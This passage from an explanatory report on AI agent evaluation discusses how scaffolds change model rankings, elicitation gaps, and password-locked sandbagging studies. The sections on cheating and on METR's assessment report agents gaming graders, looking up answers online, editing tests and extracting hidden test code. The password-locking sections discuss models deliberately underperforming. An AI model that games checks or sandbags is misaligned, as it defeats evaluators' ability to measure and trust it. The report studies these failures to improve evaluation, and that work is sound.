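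The choice of scaffolds is a likely reason the order was different. All three scaffolds in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 study were made for software work and gave the model a command line. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the usual comparison is between a specialised scaffold and a general one that sometimes did very badly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to that general baseline, and that many of the scaffolds would look far better still against one without tools. The choice of units cannot explain the different order, because models explained nine times as much variance as scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and averaging over tasks would leave that ratio about the same.

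The choice of tasks also matters, even when the models and scaffolds stay the same. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks. TUA-Bench covers general work at a command line, ALE-CLI covers professional workflows, and the third benchmark was 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. (Six further combinations used Codex or Claude Code with its own company's model, which makes 66.) Splitting the variance of their published scores for the four shared scaffolds gives:

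| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% | 6 of 10 |
| ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% | 5 of 10 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 2 of 10 |

Scaffolds look unimportant in the last row partly because the five models' average scores varied much more on Terminal-Bench 4 (7% to 54%) than on ALE-CLI (46% to 55%). Adding one weak model to a study can make scaffolds look less important without changing how any other model responds to them. For the two strongest models alone, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the shares on Terminal-Bench 4 are about 42% for the model, 13% for the scaffold and 46% for the interaction.

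Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often has more influence than the model. For Opus 5 and Astra, this depends on how the interaction between model and scaffold is counted. They add it to the scaffold's share, which then exceeds the model's. Adding it to the model's share would reverse the conclusion, and there is no good reason to assign it to either.

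The interaction column also includes chance variation, because Li and colleagues counted one run per task. On TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, a typical interaction is about 3 points, which chance alone could produce. Many of the changes in order on these two benchmarks are also very small.

### Whether a ranking survives a change of scaffold

The clearest interaction that Li and colleagues report is between Opus 5 and Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 63:

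| | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |

Opus 5 leads by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in PI. The lead in OpenHands is too small to establish that Opus 5 is better there. Even if the models had differed on only five tasks, all in Opus 5's favour, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. The 24-task change between the two scaffolds is much harder to attribute to luck. It equals 38 percentage points, or about three standard errors if the four scores are independent. Li and colleagues picked out an extreme pair of scaffolds, which weakens the evidence somewhat. The results are still fairly strong evidence that the two models respond differently to scaffolds, but only weak evidence that their order really reverses.

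Based on the transcripts, one reason for such differences may be that PI sets no time limit on commands. If a command never finishes, the agent waits until the whole task runs out of time, which ended 34 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench. Astra was partly protected because it set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI.

Another model, Kimi K3, made the same mistake in two scaffolds on a task that required moving some text in an image. It started an image editor in a way that left the program waiting for input. In PI, the model received no further output and failed at the 40-minute deadline. The openJiuwen scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, and Kimi K3 then worked out what had gone wrong and passed. The lack of a time limit on commands matters much more for models that don't set their own.

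In 25 of Kimi K3's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, errors in the connection to the model's provider cut off a turn. Li and colleagues count these runs as failures because a more robust scaffold might have recovered.

Companies' own scaffolds did not always give their models the highest scores. Claude Code gave Opus 5 its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but Opus 5 scored 7.9 points higher with OpenHands than with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex never gave Astra its highest score. None of these margins is large for a study with one run per task.

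*When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues measured how well rankings held up using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and –1 if every pair swaps. The chance that a given pair keeps its order is

$$\frac{\tau+1}{2}$$

if there are no ties. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so a pair kept its order about 58% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the order mostly survived. Chance lowers τ even when the true order is the same in both scaffolds, especially if many models have similar scores, so some of the reordering on GAIA is probably noise.

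Two models can swap places when the scaffold changes, though this seems to conflict with *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which reports that rankings stay stable under such changes. Ndzomga ranks agents, each a particular model in a particular scaffold, to find out whether a benchmark needs all its tasks to put them in order. The four agents in the invented table are, from best to worst, B with plan and review, A in the plain loop, A with plan and review, and B in the plain loop. Half the tasks might reproduce that order perfectly, and A would still beat B in the plain loop but lose to it with plan and review.

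His test of a change in scaffold works as follows:

1. Set aside all the agents that use one scaffold.
2. Using only the other agents' results, select the tasks that between 30% and 70% of attempts solved.
3. Rank the agents that were set aside by their results on the selected tasks.
4. Compare that ranking with their ranking on the full benchmark.

With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average τ was 0.80, so about 90% of pairs had the same order in both rankings. Some of this agreement is built in, because the selected tasks are also part of the full benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Ndzomga had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, random selections of the same size agreed with the full ranking just as well on average as his method did. (The other seven benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.)

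His method is useful for adding new agents to a leaderboard because it removes 44–70% of the tasks. It doesn't test whether a model that wins in one scaffold also wins in another, so his result is compatible with those of Li and colleagues.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured both kinds of stability on 22 benchmarks, using a coefficient that runs from 0, when differences in score are all noise, to 1, when they are all real and repeatable. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. When the main problem was that too few scaffolds had been tried, adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for the underlying models by at most 0.097. An evaluator who wants to rank models may therefore learn more by running 100 tasks in three scaffolds than 300 tasks in one.

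### Different routes to the same answer

You can't tell from scores how a scaffold changed the way a model works. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* using CORE-Bench, in which an agent receives the code and data from a published paper, has to get the code running and then answers questions about the results. Their corrected version has 39 tasks. They ran Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds each and used language models to help analyse the transcripts.

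A paper's code often prints a result as text and also draws it in a figure. Opus 4.6 took its answer from a figure in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 31% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold made for the benchmark. The change was larger for GPT-5.4, from 1% in Codex to 56% in CORE-Agent.

At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues attribute CORE-Agent's lower accuracy largely to failures when the agent turned to a figure because it had abandoned the code or given up. Agents that read a figure in those circumstances were right only about half the time, compared with 93% when the original code had run cleanly.

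Opus 4.6, however, solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, its best result in any scaffold. In one run it misread a figure about political news sharing and chose the wrong group. It found the error by checking the answer against its own calculation, then confirmed the right group using the original data. In Claude Code, the same model calculated the group averages directly, without looking at the figure. CORE-Agent led both models to read figures more often, but Opus 4.6 was much better at recovering when it misread one.

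A similar difference appeared when CORE-Agent's links to the data files were broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 also had faulty links on this task, but it replaced them and got the right answer. When GPT-5.4 had the data, in Codex, it diagnosed and fixed a crash in the code and passed. GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent is therefore partly due to a set-up fault that Opus 4.6 was able to fix.

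Agents that fixed the cause of an error in the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote the code from scratch. Codex runs fixed the original code 82% of the time, and CORE-Agent runs did so 49% of the time. Agents are more likely to start again when a run is already going badly, so the difference in success rates doesn't prove that rewriting causes failure.

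Nadgir and colleagues also point out that Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode but had different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. They take this as a sign that the scaffolds change which tasks the model can solve. This is weak evidence, because if every task were equally uncertain, two runs in the same scaffold would disagree on about 11 tasks by chance. Their transcripts are better evidence, since the use of figures rose from 1% to 56%, which is far too much to be chance.

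### A common scaffold or each model's best

An evaluator publishing a ranking must decide which scaffold each model gets. This choice can change which model comes first, as it does for Opus 5 and Astra on Terminal-Bench 4. Opus 5 leads by 5 tasks when both models use OpenHands, but Astra leads by 19 when both use PI. If each model gets the scaffold in which it did best, Astra leads by 2.

Running every model in the same scaffold keeps the tools, prompts and context handling the same, so differences in these cannot explain a gap between models. It also requires only one run per model. But the resulting ranking applies only to that scaffold, which may suit one model better than the others. *When Agents Fail* offers a way to choose a fairer scaffold by measuring how close each model comes to its own best score in each one. OpenCode did best on this measure and suited all three models about equally.

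Giving each model its best scaffold makes more sense for estimating what the models could do in skilled hands. Gundlach and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, and recommend the scaffold that people will actually use for predicting ordinary use. But the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. If four scaffolds are equally good for a model and each score has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing each model's scaffold on some tasks and scoring the model with it on others, as *Harness-Bench* does. A fair comparison also requires the same number of scaffolds and the same amount of tuning for each model.

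The evaluator can also publish results for several scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a single common scaffold as long as its details are public, but they also propose a full grid of models and scaffolds, with a count of the model pairs whose order changes between scaffolds. A grid requires more runs, but it lets readers see which conclusions depend on the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, Astra beat GLM-5.3 in all four shared scaffolds, so its lead over GLM-5.3 is safer to credit to the model than its lead over Opus 5.

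ARC Prize now publishes scores from both of its harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, as well as on whether it completes each level. These are GPT-6 Astra's scores on the benchmark's semi-private games, with the total cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
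|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Provider Adapter keeps Astra's private reasoning and condenses long conversations, whereas the Standard harness relies on Astra's visible notes. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster, most likely because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

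TNW notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. If the "none" setting really turns off private reasoning, those runs had no private reasoning to preserve, and most of the gap in the bottom row would have to come from how each harness preserves the record of the game.

The two harnesses reflect different views of what the benchmark should test. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games by keeping its own notes, so note-taking is part of the test in the Standard harness. OpenAI argues that an evaluation should keep the model's reasoning, because OpenAI trains its models and runs them in its products that way. On that view, a generic harness tests a model under conditions its training didn't prepare it for.

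Even when models share a harness, the comparison may be unfair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already provided. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He accepts that companies will then use different settings, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported.

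The comparison in that headline is still incomplete because OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with its own settings, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the official harness. The 38.3% also came from the public games, which seem to be easier for Sol. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. To find out which model is better with its own company's settings, an evaluator would have to run both that way on the same games.

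## Whether the scaffold revealed an ability or supplied it

When a model scores higher in a new scaffold, it may have had the ability all along, it may have learned it from the prompt, or the scaffold's author may have done part of the task. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem.

The pipeline agent already had the ability. Once the log was back in the conversation, the agent usually noticed the warning about dates and worked out what it meant. Suppose the agent could read the sales records only through a query language the company had invented. The language wouldn't be in any model's training data, but a good model might write correct queries after reading a page of rules and five worked examples. It would have that ability only while the page was in the prompt. If the scaffold included an instruction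 to check whether each shop writes the day before the month, the scaffold's author would have made the diagnosis, and the agent would only have to act on it.

Someone who says a model can debug data pipelines is predicting how it will do on other pipelines and in other people's scaffolds. The result with the restored log supports that prediction. The result with the worked examples supports it only for users who have the same examples, and the result with the hint about dates hardly supports it.

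A company that runs this one pipeline every night only needs the whole system to work, so it has no reason to care whether the model or an engineer thought of checking the dates. A safety evaluator may not care either, if an attacker could download the scaffold.

CORE-Agent contains some of its authors' knowledge of CORE-Bench, since its prompts direct the model towards reproducing published research. In tests of 2025 models, Kapoor and colleagues found that CORE-Agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and that a scaffold made for software repair beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Some of that advantage may come from better tools, so the scores alone don't show how much the authors' knowledge contributed.

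### Counting the decisions that fixed code makes

The most direct check is to read the scaffold's code and note, for each decision that makes the task hard, whether the model or the code makes it. Zhang and colleagues did this for their trade-records benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to fetch every page of records, retry after errors, remove duplicates, drop rows of totals and submit the result. In the published scaffold, ordinary code handled all five steps. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

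Zhang and colleagues state the condition for a claim about the model as

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

where $D_{\text{claimed}}$ is the set of decisions the benchmark is supposed to test and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set the scaffold leaves to the model. If a benchmark is supposed to test recovery from errors but the scaffold retries automatically, the evaluator can either return that decision to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

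With the original scaffold, all seven models tested submitted identical files on a task with duplicate records. Zhang and colleagues then returned to the models all five decisions the scaffold had made, and scored the accuracy of the submitted records. Four models were still perfect in every run, GPT-4o averaged 0.40, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

Returning decisions to the model can also add work that has little to do with the ability being tested. When code handled the paging and wrote the final file, Llama collected about 83% of the records, but when it had to do everything itself, it submitted an empty file. A larger task, with 750 records, required a single submission of about 40,000 tokens. Models were limited to 6,000 or 12,000, so none could have done well, and all did very badly.

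GPT-4o failed the task with duplicates because it requested the wrong page, not because of the duplicates. In a longer series of 30 runs, it always began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request but wrongly marked the error as retryable. GPT-4o solved the task in the 14 runs where it went on to try page 1. In the other 16, it kept requesting page 0 and submitted no records.

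The number of decisions also doesn't measure how hard each one is. A scaffold could make nine routine decisions and leave the one that matters to the model, as the ReAct scaffold did in the capture-the-flag example.

### Trying a weaker model

If a scaffold supplies most of the ability a task requires, a weaker model should do nearly as well in it. The evaluator should also run the weaker model in the baseline, since the tasks may just be easy. Suppose the pipeline scaffold raises a strong model's success rate from 20% to 50%. If it raised a much weaker model's rate from 5% to 45%, the scaffold would probably be supplying most of the ability. An increase from 5% to 8% would suggest that the strong model's gain depends on something the weaker model can't do.

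That second result would not prove that the scaffold supplies nothing, because a weak model may be unable to use the help. For example, a scaffold might contain the exact command that fixes the pipeline, but a model that often garbles its tool calls would still fail.

An evaluator can go further and test an agent that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that this agent passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, because those tasks require no particular answer and the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. Any scaffold that stops without changing the database gets credit for these tasks, whatever model it uses.

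### Control scaffolds

A control scaffold matches the new scaffold except for the part under suspicion. Suppose a colleague adds 300 words of advice to the pipeline agent's prompt. The advice says to follow a lost record back through the earlier stages and to compare how each shop writes its dates. The evaluator runs the agent 500 times with each of four prompts:

| Text added to the prompt | Success rate |
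|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 300 words on an unrelated subject | 49% |
| The advice, without any mention of shops or dates | 55% |
| The full advice | 70% |

The unrelated text made no difference, so the gain did not come from a longer prompt. When the evaluator removed the details about this task from the advice, the gain fell from 20 points to 5, so most of it came from the author's knowledge of the fault. The remaining 5 points could be chance, because the margin of error for a difference between two of these rates is about 6 points.

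Deciding which details are specific to a task takes judgement. Even the shortened advice directs the agent to earlier stages, which steers it away from its usual mistake of blaming the filter. Unrelated text can distract the model and lower its score, making the real advice look more useful than it is. The prompt with no added text guards against that.

The same idea works for a scaffold in which a second model call reviews the agent's work. As a control, the evaluator can give the agent comments that the reviewer wrote about a different task. If the score rises as much as it does with the real comments, the agent probably benefited from having another try.

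Another option is to freeze the scaffold and test it on tasks written afterwards. The scaffold's author cannot have included their answers, and a model trained before the tasks existed cannot have memorised them. The baseline has to run on the new tasks too. The new tasks should not come from the same template as the old ones, or they may share a shortcut like LiveMath's stock sentence.

The hint about dates would pass this test only if the new pipelines also had problems with dates. But if the advice contained an experienced engineer's method for debugging any pipeline, it would help on new tasks too, even though the engineer had supplied the method. Success on later tasks therefore shows that the help is general, but it doesn't show that the model already had the ability.

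### Worked examples taken from the test set

A scaffold can also contain answers that its author never meant to include. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that the official few-shot agent for τ-bench loads a few worked examples into its prompt, and that these overlap with the benchmark's test set. They cite Kapoor and colleagues, who found the problem while building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

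Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent before using language models to search the transcripts. In that search, they found that the example file for the airline tasks contained actual test tasks. They discarded the results without estimating how much the leak had raised them. According to the leaderboard's page for the benchmark, *TAU-bench Airline*, the team removed the agent's scores on 8 December 2025.

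The original finding concerns the airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested retail tasks, so the finding does not show that the leak affected their few-shot results, but they still advise caution about those results. In their small comparison, the few-shot scaffold tied for first place when used with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and did worse than the tool-calling scaffold when used with the other two models. The largest difference they reported was between two other scaffolds, so the leak cannot have affected it.

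Searching the scaffold's files for text from the test tasks before any runs would catch exact copies like these. An evaluator who finds a leak later can estimate its effect by comparing the scaffold's gain on the leaked tasks with its gain on the others. A leak also undermines claims about the whole system, because customers' new requests won't be in the example file.

### Answers that an agent can find online

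An agent with web access can find answers online even if the scaffold contains none. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of this on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. In each case, an agent found the official answer either in a research paper or in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found similar cases in its records of Cybench. Many of the benchmark's tasks come from past competitions whose participants have published their solutions. GPT-5 downloaded one such solution, searched it for text in the secret string's format and submitted the match. CAISI counted three successes of this kind by GPT-5 and one by o3, an earlier OpenAI model. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair, in which the bug was already fixed.

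This can distort a scaffold comparison if only the new scaffold has a search tool. The score may rise because the agent researches better or because it finds the answers online, and reading the transcripts is the best way to tell which. Cutting off the web removes the problem but also prevents legitimate uses, such as reading a program's documentation. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a compromise by CAISI, which now runs its coding evaluations offline but lets agents in its cyber evaluations install software packages and visit approved sites.

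An agent can sometimes find a task's answer even without internet access. A copy of a software project may include later history that contains the fix. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that its staff had left accessible.

### Cheating

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. They treat looking up answers as one form of cheating. The other is "grader gaming", where an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work.

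Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or understanding that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* explains that validity depends on the evaluator's intentions, regardless of the model's. It also notes that an agent that can write and run code has many more opportunities to find unintended solutions. A scaffold with more tools can therefore raise a score by making cheating easier.

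CAISI had language models search its old transcripts for cheating. The reviewing models received the intended solution to each task and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating. These are the shares of all runs in which an agent succeeded by cheating:

| Benchmark | Method | Share of runs |
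|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code to fit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a known security flaw to cause a particular effect, such as making a server stop responding. GPT-4o caused this effect on one task by sending the server an endless stream of random data. Several models exploited the same loopholes, which suggests that success rates depend heavily on how carefully the tasks are built. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two later changes to prevent cheating reduced agents' success rates by up to 32.5%.

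CAISI describes these shares as lower bounds because its reviewers may have missed cases. The runs also came from models released in 2025 or earlier, so the low rates are weak evidence about current models. CAISI cites research by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used coding tasks no agent could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more.

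Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On Cybench, all 14 models in CAISI's analysis tried to guess the secret string at least once, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, which had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring. A different scaffold could make such attempts succeed. Guessing is more likely to work if the agent gets 50 submissions and learns whether each one was right, and an agent that can reach the grader's files may be able to change the result.

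Cheating can easily account for a modest gain. In the earlier comparison on 100 debugging tasks, the new scaffold solved 52 and the baseline 44. If 5 of the 52 successes came from looking up the answer and the evaluator counts those as failures, the gain falls from 8 percentage points to 3. Reviewers should check both sets of runs by the same rules.

Telling the agent the rules also helps. CAISI found that its CVE-Bench prompt had forbidden agents to look up any more information about the vulnerability, although CAISI considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. The new prompt allows that download, forbids looking up ready-made attacks, and warns that causing the intended effect by other means will count as a failure. Two scaffolds being compared need the same rules, because otherwise a difference in cheating may be mistaken for a difference in ability.

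### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026) published an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR's agents can make intermediate submissions on some tasks, and in some of these submissions Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

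METR's usual procedure is to flag suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, after which several people review them and settle the scores. For Sol, it calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
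| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts a long task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing twice and cheating three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If it had cheated in all six runs, the rate would be 0% with cheating counted as failure and 100% with cheating counted as success, and discarding those runs would leave no data.

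If the model cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, counting those runs as failures underestimates its ability and makes the horizon too short. The rule does suit someone who wants to know how often the system will do the work as instructed.

If we count cheating as success, we assume the agent would have solved all of those tasks without the exploit. Finding hidden source code takes some skill, but it may not be the skill the task is meant to test, and the same trick might work on a task of any length.

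Discarding the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well in them as in its honest runs of the same task. This seems doubtful, because a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck, and the remaining runs would then overstate its ability. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left several informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

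METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, because the result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements. Even the standard rule gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours, and it relies on reviewers having caught all the cheating.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

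METR believes the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Two scaffolds could therefore produce different horizons under the standard rule even if the model were equally capable in both. To check for this, an evaluator could close the known loopholes and rerun the affected tasks in both scaffolds. That would also provide runs without cheating on the long tasks where Sol's results are missing, as long as the model didn't find new loopholes.

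## What a remaining failure shows, and when to stop

In the comparison on 100 debugging tasks, the agent failed 48 with the new pipeline scaffold. The evaluator may suspect that the model cannot do those tasks, but the result doesn't establish this. One success shows that a model can do a task, as long as the scaffold didn't do the hard part. A failure shows only that the model did not do it with the prompts, tools and budget it had. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the scaffolds an evaluator has tried and $\mathcal{H}$ for all the scaffolds someone could reasonably build. Then

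$$\max_{H\in\mathcal{T}} p(M,H,t) \;\le\; \max_{H\in\mathcal{H}} p(M,H,t)$$

An evaluator measures how well the model performs with the elicitation methods they tried, but a claim that the model cannot do something is about the best performance any method could elicit. The difference between the two is the elicitation gap.

Suppose one in ten reasonable scaffolds would let a model solve a certain task. An evaluator who tries five at random has a 59% chance of finding none that work ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). If fifty users each try their own scaffold after the model's release, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds. Five scaffolds from a single team are probably less informative than five random ones, because a team tends to repeat its assumptions. For example, all five might drop old messages and so lose the pipeline's log.

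Under METR's protocol for measuring autonomous abilities, evaluators who want to show that a model is below some threshold should repeat all the tasks until the 95% confidence interval lies below it, correcting for having checked the results along the way. Otherwise, they should treat the model as above the threshold. The interval accounts for luck in the runs, but more runs don't show whether the model would do better with a scaffold that nobody tried.

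An evaluator can get a more useful upper estimate by asking which failures better elicitation would probably remove. Suppose the 48 failures consist of 10 spurious failures, 12 tradeoffs and 26 real failures, in METR's terms:

| How the evaluator counts the failures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All as failures | 52% |
| Spurious failures as successes | 62% |
| Spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 74% |

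Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate the success rate, but that matters less for an upper estimate, which should err high. Even 74% is not a strict limit, because someone may still think of a scaffold that helps with the real failures.

### What people could get from a model and what it might do in deployment

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two risks that an upper estimate can cover. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building scaffolds for it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in deployment brings out an ability it didn't show in the tests.

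The human-bounding estimate uses a team of testers to stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so the evaluator has to compare the two groups' labour and skill. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber lone terrorists and be more skilled. The contractors could not match the whole open-source community, but they can read whatever it publishes, so they should keep up with lone attackers if they repeat the tests as methods improve.

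A skilled team is not enough for the generalization-bounding estimate. The model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation). It may also avoid harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would do a task when it could do better in its own way. If it underperforms whenever it recognises a certain kind of task, it may do so in ten different scaffolds, and the ten failures would then be much weaker evidence than they look. The evaluator needs some reason to think that the elicitation would have removed any such behaviour.

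### Recovering abilities hidden behind a password

One way to find out is to hide an ability in a model on purpose and see whether elicitation recovers it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this as follows:

1. They trained a fairly strong model for a task, such as a coding model with seven billion parameters.
2. They trained a much weaker model to imitate the strong one's answers, which it did badly.
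3. They fine-tuned a copy of the original strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and the weak model's answers when it didn't.
4. They tried to recover the strong performance without using the password.

The locked model's score with the password shows how much there is to recover. An evaluator never has this figure for an ordinary model.

Greenblatt and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on correct answers, mostly written by GPT-4. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information and is easier to memorise.

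A prompt can unlock such a model only if it happens to trigger the good behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the evaluator doesn't have to find the trigger. Redwood Research argues that a model should be able to learn a rule as simple as "do not sandbag" from a few examples, just as it can be trained out of refusals with a few. The rule also seems to carry over between subjects. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both programming and mathematics, training it on examples from one could unlock the other, even when the two had different passwords. Examples from a subject they had never locked did not help much.

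The examples have to be good. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked model did better than Llama but stayed below its own performance with the password, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Human demonstrations can have the same problem if the model's best strategy differs from a human's. On the RE-Bench research tasks, according to Redwood Research, agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might make them worse.

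If nobody can write good examples but someone can recognise a correct answer, the evaluator can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. They recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining errors in code. They did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and rarely produced a correct solution. The method failed when the locked model produced random text, because there were no good answers to reinforce.

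### Sandbagging models on which prompting works better

Later results are less favourable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, compared several methods on four open models that they had instructed to answer questions wrongly. These are the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%:

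| Model | No elicitation | Answer started for the model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |

In prefilling, the evaluator starts the model's answer with a few words that commit it to the correct answer, then lets the model continue. The fine-tuning column shows results for LoRA, which trains just a small number of added parameters, here on only four examples.

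Neither prompting nor fine-tuning was always better. An evaluator who tried only examples in the prompt would have greatly improved Qwen's performance but worsened Mistral's. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between trials. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all of Qwen's parameters, it averaged 63.6% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points. One unsuccessful attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do better.

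Even without elicitation, Llama's first score of 16.5% suggests that it could identify some of the correct answers and avoided them, since random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right. Agent tasks rarely provide this kind of evidence. The chance of repairing a program by guessing is already close to zero, so a score can't fall noticeably below it.

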